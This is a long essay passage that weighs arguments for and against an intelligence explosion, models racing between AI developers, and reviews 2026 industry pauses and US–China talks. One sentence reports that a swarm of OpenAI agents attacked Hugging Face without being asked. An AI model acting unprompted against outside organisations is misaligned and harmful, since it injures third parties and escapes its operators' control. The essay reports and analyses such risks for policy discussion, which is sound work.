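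The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a more extreme case in 1985. If AI systems design computer chips, and each doubling of chip speed doubles the speed of the designers, then a first doubling that takes two years is followed by one that takes a year, then one that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit within four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and points out that it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, because a mind can become faster without becoming smarter. He accepts that physical limits would stop either process before it reached infinity, but doubts that human thinking is anywhere near those limits.

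The growth equations for accelerating technology treat improvement as continuous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, instead models it as separate trips round a feedback loop, and calls the time each trip takes the generation time. In this model, ability becomes infinite at a finite date only if infinitely many trips fit into a finite period and their combined gains grow without limit. The first condition requires generation times to shrink fast enough, so if they cannot fall below some minimum, there is no mathematical singularity, however much each trip adds.

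Shrinking doubling times are not enough by themselves either. If a machine's doublings took 12 months, then 6, then 4, then 3, and so on, the total time would still grow without limit. Even so, the machine would double its ability 20 times in 43 months, well ahead of the machine in the 80 percent column.

The Forethought paper considers a minimum generation time very likely. Some loops, such as rewriting the software around an AI model, take only seconds but affect a small part of the whole system. Training a new model takes months, and replacing the technology that prints the finest computer chips could take decades. Suppose that in the 80 percent example each trip doubles ability and no trip can take less than three months. The first seven doublings happen on schedule, in 47 months, and each later one takes three months. By month 60 the machine is about 2,000 times as able as at the start,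 instead of infinitely able.

The practical problem remains even if growth never becomes infinite. In the path the paper considers most plausible, progress starts at the pace of human research, speeds up as machines take over more of the work, settles into much faster exponential growth and finally levels off. If AI only ran the human research programme ten times as fast, it would still produce a decade's worth of progress every year.

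### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, which is more than most critics concede. But he doubts that their intelligence could keep accelerating until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours, and he gives five reasons.

One of his reasons is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Growth on this scale is so unusual that a few suggestive considerations cannot make it credible. This is fair, but it only establishes how much evidence the defenders need, so most of the argument has to come from his other reasons.

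He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and Moore's law held only because companies used more labour and money. Thorstad stresses that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so artificial researchers would face it too.

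The semiconductor case also supports the other side, because chips kept improving as the research effort grew. In an intelligence explosion, each advance would itself enlarge the effort, since more efficient AI systems could do more research on the same computers. Thorstad is right that the problems would get harder, but it is unclear whether the research effort would grow faster than the difficulty. People can try to measure this.

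Thorstad's next two reasons are bottlenecks and physical constraints. By Amdahl's law, the steps that can't be sped up limit how fast self-improvement can go, and mines, power stations and chip factories all take time to build. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers replies that foreseeable energy supplies should be enough for many generations of AI+, and that evolution is unlikely to have stopped just short of the maximum possible intelligence. His reply makes it plausible that the limits are distant, but it does less to answer the objection about bottlenecks, which can slow progress long before any limit is near.

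The last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972 (114 billion, up from 3,500), but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

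Whether progress in chess and Go looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. The Forethought paper points out that the usual rating system, Elo, is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. This weakens Thorstad's evidence from games, though not his evidence from weather forecasts. The choice of scale is also a problem for Chalmers. He admits that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, so "proportionate" has no definite meaning until somebody chooses a scale and defends it.

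Chalmers defends proportionality only briefly, noting that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to the difference between a computer and nothing important. Thorstad's reply is stronger. He argues that one example from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that returns will hold up over many generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example concerns design ability, not intelligence.

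However, Chalmers's argument also works if intelligence is replaced with any ability that improves the capacity to create systems with more of that same ability, such as programming. Other abilities would then rise too, provided they correlate with programming. Chalmers considers this correlation more plausible for science than for happiness.

Thorstad is equally unpersuaded by Bostrom's later version, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), which treats the speed of improvement as a fraction:

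rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. Bostrom suggests several reasons why recalcitrance might stay low. For example, an AI that knows little could read the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad agrees that this would help, but a system can make this improvement only once, and an explosion needs a long series of improvements.

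### One machine or a whole economy?

Hall objects on economic grounds to the idea that a single machine might improve itself overnight. In Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009), he estimates that 30,000 people in the United States work on problems relevant to AI. If together they produce progress at the pace of Moore's law, about 60 percent a year by his figures, each contributes about 0.002 percent. In his view, a single human-level AI that worked only on itself would do no better, and would gain far more by working as an accountant and spending its salary on new hardware every year.

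Getting smarter does not solve the machine's problem, because the market improves too. The machine may become better at building chips, but so will Intel. Hall concludes that a machine working alone would fall steadily further behind, even if it spent all its resources on research and 300 people were enough to sustain Moore's law.

He then considers a much more favourable case, in which all 30,000 researchers resign and use their salaries to pay for AI copies of themselves. Cheaper hardware and better software together would raise the workforce to the equivalent of about 5 billion people in ten years. Hall thinks nobody is likely to reach this upper limit. It is still an enormous acceleration, so his argument is much stronger against a lone machine outrunning everybody than against an intelligence explosion spread across an economy.

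The argument also assumes that companies will sell their best improvements, but a company that made a decisive discovery might keep it to itself. His evidence is also partly out of date. He reasoned that if programming were easy for AI, programmers would already have assistants that drastically improved their work, and in 2009 they did not. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, although this alone does not mean that those companies progress drastically faster.

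Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, had argued about much the same question on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008, mainly over whether the change would be local or global. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into the design of minds might make an enormous difference, and that an AI able to rewrite itself could find them quickly and overtake the rest of the world. Hanson thought ability consists mostly of many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, which people and firms get from one another, so no project would pull far ahead of the economy it traded with. Hall's calculation supports Hanson's view.

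Hall also asks, in Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*, whether self-improving machines would be smarter than people or just faster. He distinguishes IQ, which stays fairly stable through life, from the knowledge and methods of the scientific community, which keep growing. Scientists today are probably no cleverer on average than those of Galileo's time, but they know far more. Hall thinks a self-improving AI would resemble the whole community running at high speed. A brain made of 100,000 top human minds, each running 100 times faster than normal, would deserve the name "hyperhuman", but it would understand only what those people could have understood given enough centuries. On this view, adding AI to history would change only the dates on the curve of knowledge.

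Hall argues mainly that a community of people could carry out any computation an AI performs, if they had enough time. That is true in principle, but carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. A thousand clerks could execute a chess program step by step and have no idea why it moved the knight. Hall may still be right that AI will only be faster, but this argument does not show it. If he is right, the future is less mysterious than Vinge supposed, though centuries of discovery in a few years could still be too fast for anyone to control.

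### Why would the machine bother?

In MIT Technology Review's *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (2009), the neuroscientist Ed Boyden argues that intelligence achieves little without the drive to pursue a goal, and that this drive may not survive as intelligence grows. Neither Good nor Hall discusses the assumption that it will. A very advanced mind might work out that the sun will eventually burn out, decide that inventing a smarter machine is pointless, and play video games. It might see so many possibilities that it could not choose between them, or invent entertainments that satisfied its desires more easily than real achievements could.

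Boyden compares the result to a fixed point in mathematics, a value that a function leaves unchanged and that often draws nearby values towards it. If each generation of machines were a little more distracted than the last, repeated self-design would settle into a steady state. He concludes that engineers must find a way to build in motivation that renews itself as intelligence increases.

Chalmers would call this a motivational defeater, so it does not contradict his premises. An advocate could reply that one AI+ that badly wanted to create its successor would be enough. Chalmers thinks this may be correct if such a system comes first. If it comes later, other AI+ systems might be able to control it. The objection has little force for now, because companies assign AI research to their systems and do not rely on the systems' own ambition. It would matter more if people also let the systems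 decide whether to continue the research.

### The evidence from 2026

Good and Chalmers wrote before AI systems did any significant AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) compiles what companies have since reported. Its co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to Anthropic, AI systems wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic also says that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 percent early in 2026 to 26 percent in August.

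Anthropic measured its own work and used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 percent. The figures also measure how much of the work AI does, not how fast the research advances. If 26 percent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 35 percent faster. This is only a rough guide, because AI also speeds up some of the rest, but it helps explain how Anthropic could automate so much and still find no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

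Faster research would not make a singularity inevitable either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one for epidemics. Improvements compound from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. In the simplest version of this model, more productive researchers speed up progress without changing the number.

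On 15 September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published an estimate of whether the feedback is strong enough. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another. Better algorithms affect the rate of further discovery directly, usually by making new ideas harder to find. They also make AI systems more capable, which helps with finding new ideas. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

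direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

In an invented example, if the direct effect is 0.3 and the indirect effects are 0.8 and 0.5, the total is 0.3 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.7, and growth slows unless people add more researchers or computers. If capability helped discovery twice as much, the total would be 1.1, and progress would accelerate without extra resources.

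To apply this to real systems, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculate that to reach the threshold, each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in productivity, compared with the fourfold gain required. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", although they appear to be getting stronger.

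The 9 percent is a rough estimate that depends on reports of how much AI helps engineers. Two of the authors work at METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, and discussed the project in a July 2026 note. METR (2026) describes the calibration as very loose and a first draft. The note lists several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

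Chan and colleagues take the possibility more seriously, mainly because they ask what would happen after full automation. They expect progress to accelerate if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1 and to fade if it is below 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. This does not contradict Cunningham and colleagues, whose figure describes the present, when AI does only part of the work. Chan and colleagues agree that current gains in productivity are below the threshold, but think that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

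The scale is also very different from that of Hall's lone accountant. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers.

It is much less certain that nothing else would get in the way. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as AI systems grow, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace beyond 2028. AI systems can learn mathematics and coding from automatic checks on their answers, but learning biology may depend on slow experiments. Training runs can take three months or more, which sets a minimum time between generations. Nobody has good data on which research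 tasks will be hard to automate.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two feedback loops in a simulation. Research in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. When AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of research elsewhere, the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. The result follows from the model's assumptions. It is also not fully independent support for Chan and colleagues, because Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek co-wrote both papers.

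The essay *Lossy self-improvement* predicts a more linear path, in which AI becomes central to AI development but repetition and wasted effort increase as companies add more agents and computers. This is a variant of Thorstad's argument about diminishing returns, and it could be true even if every individual agent kept getting better.

Some forecasters expect the explosion very soon. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Such a forecast is an estimate of what people and companies will probably do, so even a correct one would not show that they had no alternative.

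AI companies hold most of the data that would improve these estimates. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms become more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. With those numbers, outsiders could judge much better whether the feedback has crossed the threshold, but they still could not tell how long it would stay past it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that returns over any limited period are compatible with both an explosion and a slowdown later.

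## Inevitable because no one can afford to stop?

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was motivational, such as a deliberate decision to hold back. Vinge had argued in 1993 that no such decision could last. Even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", he expected work towards superhuman intelligence to continue. He reasoned that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one only makes sure that someone else gets it first.

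This argument doesn't require anyone to want a singularity. A firm buys better software to cut its costs, an army buys it to react faster than its enemy, and their spending funds the next round of research. This cycle is the process that conditional inevitability needs. Unlike Good's argument, this one applies even while machines contribute nothing to their own design.

Vinge also argues that competition would undermine safety measures. Drexler believed that people could confine superhuman machines and still use their results. One method would be to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge thinks any rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine.

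He still thinks people can make the result less hostile to them by setting the initial conditions. "We are the initiators", he writes. He compares the singularity to an avalanche that small things can trigger, and says it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

### What the argument takes for granted

Vinge's argument needs three premises that he does not spell out:

- More than one actor is able to carry on. If a single company had the only path to superhuman AI, its decision to stop would settle the matter.
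- The prize is worth the risk to whoever is deciding, and coming second is much worse than coming first.
- Nobody can enforce an agreement to stop, either because cheating is hard to detect or because nobody can make it cost more than it gains.

All three are matters of degree, and laws and technology can change them. The argument also doesn't establish when a singularity would happen. If the leader stops and the runner-up is ten years behind, someone else still gets there first, but ten years later than the leader would have.

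A small model shows how the premises work together. Two developers, A and B, can each race or hold back. Getting there first is worth 10 points. If both hold back, each gets 6 points from cautious progress. In a disaster, each loses 100 points, whoever causes it. If both race, each has an even chance of getting there first, and a disaster becomes more likely because both take fewer precautions. The table gives A's average payoff for two levels of danger.

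| Chance of disaster | A's choice | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% if one races, 2% if both do | Hold back | 6 | −1 |
| | Race | 9 | 3 |
| 5% if one races, 8% if both do | Hold back | 6 | −5 |
| | Race | 5 | −3 |

When the danger is small, A does better by racing, whatever B does. A gets 9 points instead of 6 if B doesn't race, and 3 instead of −1 if B does. B is in the same position, so both race and get 3 points each, when they could have had 6 each if neither had raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the situation Vinge describes.

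At the higher level of danger, A does better to hold back if B does too, so mutual restraint is stable. With these numbers, this holds whenever the chance of disaster from a lone racer is above 4 percent, because the expected loss then exceeds the 4 extra points that the winner gains. Mutual racing is also stable, because if B races anyway, the danger already exists and A loses less by racing too. Which outcome occurs depends on what each expects the other to do.

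The developers act on their own estimates of the danger, which may be wrong. If B thinks the risk is 1 percent, B will race, and A's best response is to race too, even if A is sure the risk is 5 percent. One optimist is therefore enough to start the race, unless A thinks that joining in would make disaster much more likely (above 10 percent in this example).

In the low-danger game, a penalty of more than 3 points for racing makes mutual restraint stable, and a penalty of more than 4 makes restraint the better choice whatever the other side does. Repeated play can also make restraint stable, without an outside enforcer, if each side responds to any cheating by racing in every later round. Cheating then gains 3 points now and loses 3 in each later round, so it isn't worthwhile for a player who values each round at least half as much as the one before. But if one victory gives the winner a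 permanent lead, there is no later round in which to punish the last act of cheating, so restraint should be easier to maintain early in a race than near its end.

Universal abstention also becomes less likely as the number of actors grows. If each actor independently abstains with probability 0.95, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³, or about 0.86, for three actors and 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, for twenty. For twenty actors to have a 0.86 chance, each would have to abstain with probability 0.992. The chance also falls over time. If 0.95 is the probability for a single year, the chance that three actors all abstain for ten years is about 0.21.

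The weak point of this second model is its assumption that actors decide independently. Actors watch one another, and they may all depend on the same chip factories or face the same law. If they all made the same decision, the chance that every one of them abstains would be 0.95, however many there were. But dependence can also make universal restraint less likely, since one defection may persuade the rest that restraint is pointless.

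### Giving up whole fields, or small parts of them

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed relinquishment in Wired magazine in 2000. He feared technologies that copy themselves, above all engineered germs, nanotechnology and intelligent robots. He thought verifying an agreement to give them up would be difficult but possible.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted that the dangers were real. He had first drawn Joy's attention to them, and he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. But he opposed giving up a whole field. He argued that nanotechnology could not be cancelled like a single project, because it follows from a trend towards miniaturisation across technology and many groups pursue it for different reasons. He thought a ban would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly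 on deadly expertise. He also thought it wrong to tell millions of cancer patients that their treatments were cancelled because someone might misuse the same research.

Two of Kurzweil's arguments are in tension. To show that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, he quotes Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whom he thinks right on this point and deplorable on the rest. Kaczynski argues that modern medicine depends on chemistry, physics, computer science and expensive equipment that only a rich, advanced society can supply. But if nanotechnology also depends on so much else, a terrorist group cut off from normal industry would struggle to develop it. His fear of underground development is more convincing for engineered germs, which Kurzweil expected a routine laboratory could make.

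Kurzweil also calls relinquishment "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". That is true of a competitor that gives up a valuable technology alone. If all competitors gave it up together, they would lose its benefits but none would fall behind the others, so the possibility of an agreement matters a great deal.

His own proposal is "fine-grained" relinquishment. He supports a Foresight Institute guideline under which nanotechnologists would not build anything able to copy itself in a natural environment, and he suggests banning machines that carry their own instructions for replication. In a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, replicating machines would instead have to fetch the instructions from a secure central server. A terrorist could ignore these rules as easily as Joy's, but legitimate manufacturers would have little reason to. They would find these rules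 easier to keep than Joy's because they would give up less, since a nanofactory that works only while connected to a server is nearly as useful as one that works anywhere.

Kurzweil relies on defences against the remaining danger and offers computer viruses as a test case. He estimates that they do less than 0.1 percent as much damage as the computers they infect do good, because defences improved along with the viruses. He expects people to respond far more intensely to anything lethal. But antivirus companies learned mostly from attacks that had already succeeded, and that method is poorly suited to a threat whose first success might leave no chance to learn.

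Glenn Reynolds, a law professor, moved further from Joy's position. According to the Foresight Institute, he argued in Popular Mechanics that research on nanotechnology and AI should speed up for safety's sake, a view Foresight called counterintuitive but had itself discussed for years. Kurzweil's fear of underground development gives one reason to agree, because if somebody will build the technology regardless, careful people should build it first and have defences ready.

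This works only if the careful people speed up and the reckless ones don't. Suppose the careful people are 12 months ahead of a reckless group and need 18 months to prepare defences once they have the technology. If they alone speed up by six months, they finish in time. If the reckless group speeds up equally, by copying their results or working harder in response, the lead is still 12 months, the defences still come six months too late, and the danger arrives sooner.

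### Restraints that held and restraints that failed

Nuclear weapons are a hard test of Vinge's argument because their military advantage is obvious. At a press conference in March 1963, President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them now, more than sixty years later. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most of the world's countries promised not to build a bomb and agreed to inspections, and many of them could have built one. South Africa made six and then dismantled them. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, so restraint has not been perfect, but it has been far better than "someone else will get them first" would suggest.

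However, five countries had already tested a bomb by the time the treaty opened for signature. The invention of the bomb is a better parallel to a singularity, and restraint failed there. Fear of a German bomb helped to start the Manhattan Project and led many scientists to join it. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, but the work continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, almost everyone else stayed, and the United States tested its weapon in July 1945.

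In 1969 President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons, a precedent that Joy cited. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned their development and stockpiling, but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it but, as Vinge would expect, cheated for years, secretly running an enormous programme that Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Contrary to what Vinge would expect, the United States kept to its decision, most likely because a country with thousands of nuclear warheads gained little from biological weapons.

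Biologists have also paused research voluntarily. In July 1974 Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter in Science asking laboratories worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombined DNA. They complied until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, let most of the work resume under safety rules. The researchers were few, knew one another and depended on a small number of public funders. The pause lasted about seven months and prevented nothing in the long run, since human insulin from engineered bacteria was on sale within a decade, but it did get the rules written before the work resumed.

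Restraint failed with the gene editing of embryos. The organisers of an international summit declared in December 2015 that it would be irresponsible to create edited babies before scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins, and a court later sent him to prison for three years. The tools were cheap and thousands of laboratories had them, so this was close to the case of twenty actors who each have a small chance of going ahead.

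These histories suggest that restraint lasts when there is little to gain or an ally supplies a substitute, and when cheating requires something large enough for inspectors to find. AI meets only the second condition. Training the most capable models takes data centres full of scarce chips, which are easier to find than a gene-editing kit. But companies sell every improvement in AI as soon as they have it, whereas nobody made money from each small improvement in biological weapons. Recombinant DNA is the closest commercial parallel, and the restraint on that research was meant to be temporary.

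### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 several AI companies slowed down voluntarily. In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In the sentence Reece (2026) quotes on his blog, the signatories say only that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time".

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for its attempts. During the pause, OpenAI secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* adds that OpenAI's largest planned training run was also on hold. OpenAI later said that this run resumed on 28 August.

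On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the whole industry to slow the improvement of its models. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about controlling strong models from the weak ones they had. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

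He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. Third, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. The first step addresses how to detect cheating, and the other two would achieve little without that. Anthropic committed to the first step alone.

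Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse, but it does not delay an intelligence explosion if the company keeps using the model to build the next one.

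OpenAI paused again in September, this time both training and evaluation of its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that the company was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals kept to comparable standards. OpenAI was in the position of developer A in the payoff table, who knows that it is holding back but not whether B is.

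At the end of the month, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei credits it with advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no legal penalty.

The longest announced delay came on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great and that safe AI is possible. But Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour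 matches human intentions). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the launch of models.

The delay was partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale internal research continued, although dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were to follow.

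These pauses refute the most literal version of Vinge's premise, that no competitor can risk stopping even briefly. OpenAI and Anthropic are close rivals, and each held back while the other was free to continue, yet neither collapsed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but a broker also began recommending them that day, so the rise cannot measure what investors thought of the delay.

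The pauses are much weaker evidence about restraint that lasts for years. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that delays by six weeks may therefore fall behind a rival but still be able to compete. He puts Chinese models six to twelve months behind, so a two-year delay would be longer than that gap too, and no company has tried one.

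Six weeks is also a short time given how fast the work is moving. WPXI reports that METR, after studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that did nothing for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in about 92 weeks at the earlier pace.

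It is also unclear how much the companies gave up by pausing. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the software firm Savvi AI, said in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* that training costs billions of dollars while most business customers don't use the newest models. A company might therefore earn more by selling the models it already has. If she is right, companies gain less from racing than Vinge assumed, and the pauses are little evidence of whether a company would hold back when doing so meant a serious loss. Minyang Jiang of the lending company Credibly sided with Vinge, saying that companies that pull back would lose ground to those that keep going.

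### From promises to rules

Both companies now say they want rules for everyone. On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, which would loosen as safety methods improve. It argued that without shared standards the more cautious companies would be at a "competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*). It also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and that every leading company should be willing to promise the same. This is conditional relinquishment, and much depends on who decides whether building superintelligence would mean giving up that control.

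According to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a longer Chinese version of the report on the two proposals, the main difference is that Amodei wants Congress to give an agency the power to block dangerous models. OpenAI doesn't explain what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It would measure a model's intelligence mainly by perplexity, a score for how well the model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons between them hard. A limit that nobody can check across companies would do little to reassure developer A about developer B.

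Amodei's proposed law would also limit the speed of self-improvement. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is already trying a voluntary 14-day wait. If a generation of models takes 90 days to develop, a 14-day wait makes each cycle about 16 percent longer, and a 90-day wait doubles it. These figures are upper limits, because researchers can keep using older models in the meantime.

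In Kurzweil's terms, this is fine-grained relinquishment, since it leaves most AI research alone. It will be harder to keep than a ban on free-living nanomachines, because using the best model to build the next one may give the largest advantage.

The law is one obstacle to an agreement. If competitors agreed to slow down together, a court could treat them as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" without government support. Legislators could therefore change part of what makes an agreement unenforceable, though not the advantages of automation.

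Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues more broadly that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because profit drives technology and regulation changes what is profitable. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the companies should be trusted to police themselves. His argument works well within one country, but Vinge would answer that a national law only moves the competition abroad.

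### Washington and Beijing

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Trump rejected the call to slow down in September and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly. It had some grounds for suspicion, since The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China and insists that a slowdown must not let it overtake the United States.

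A government that believes the winner takes everything will behave like a player in the low-danger game even if it is wrong. Trump's remark is therefore evidence for Vinge's prediction about how governments behave, but not of how large the prize is.

At their September summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. That month, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) noted that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. According to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), Bessent's remarks left it unclear whether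 the incident channel was working.

When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Trump also called for caution but opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI.

An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. Shared testing methods might also bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together, which would help because one optimist can start a race in this game. Neither measure limits how fast anyone may build. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years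 after the first nuclear test, while Amodei's figures put China at most a year behind the United States.

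## Whether a singularity depends on molecular nanotechnology

The pauses and negotiations of 2026 were about AI, but many earlier writers on the singularity expected molecular manufacturing to matter just as much. Some of their forecasts make sense only if molecular manufacturing works.

These commentators expected each technology to help produce the other. Nanofactories would give AI researchers all the hardware they could use. A superintelligence would design the nanofactories and so gain control over matter as well as information.

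Bostrom considered the possible combinations in 1998. He thought that either technology would fairly soon lead to the other, and he left open which would come first. By nanotechnology he meant a mature form that includes a nearly general assembler, a machine able to build almost anything chemistry permits.

If nanotechnology came first, computers more powerful than a brain would be easy to build. Programmers could then try neural networks and genetic algorithms, and he guessed that these would succeed within perhaps a few years of adequate hardware becoming available. If they failed, the first superintelligences might be uploads of outstanding human brains running at high speed. If uploading failed too, the singularity would not happen until the software was developed.

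Bostrom thought a singularity might still occur with superintelligence but without molecular nanotechnology. The most extreme physical changes, such as the Earth becoming a giant computer in a few days, would not happen. But much could still change very quickly, especially if one counts thoughts and experiences among the important features of the world.

He expected nanotechnology alone to bring very fast progress by the standards of the time, but not a singularity. People would still have to design the products, and complex machines and medical instruments are hard to design even if a factory can make them perfectly. He thought several years would pass before nanofactories made most things.

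Bostrom didn't discuss a world with neither superintelligence nor molecular nanotechnology. Vinge's singularity could not happen there because it requires a superhuman intellect, but Hanson's jump in economic growth could happen, since it needs only machines that match human workers.

### Hardware, software and the order of arrival

In *Vinge's Singularity*, Mike Treder (2008) questioned whether nanofactories would be enough to produce AI. He imagined fitting a supercomputer of the day into a device the size of a grain of sand, then networking thousands or millions of these devices. That should be enough hardware for a brute-force approach to superintelligence. But he asked where the software would come from, and whether people would first have to understand how intelligence arises from the brain, glands and sensory organs.

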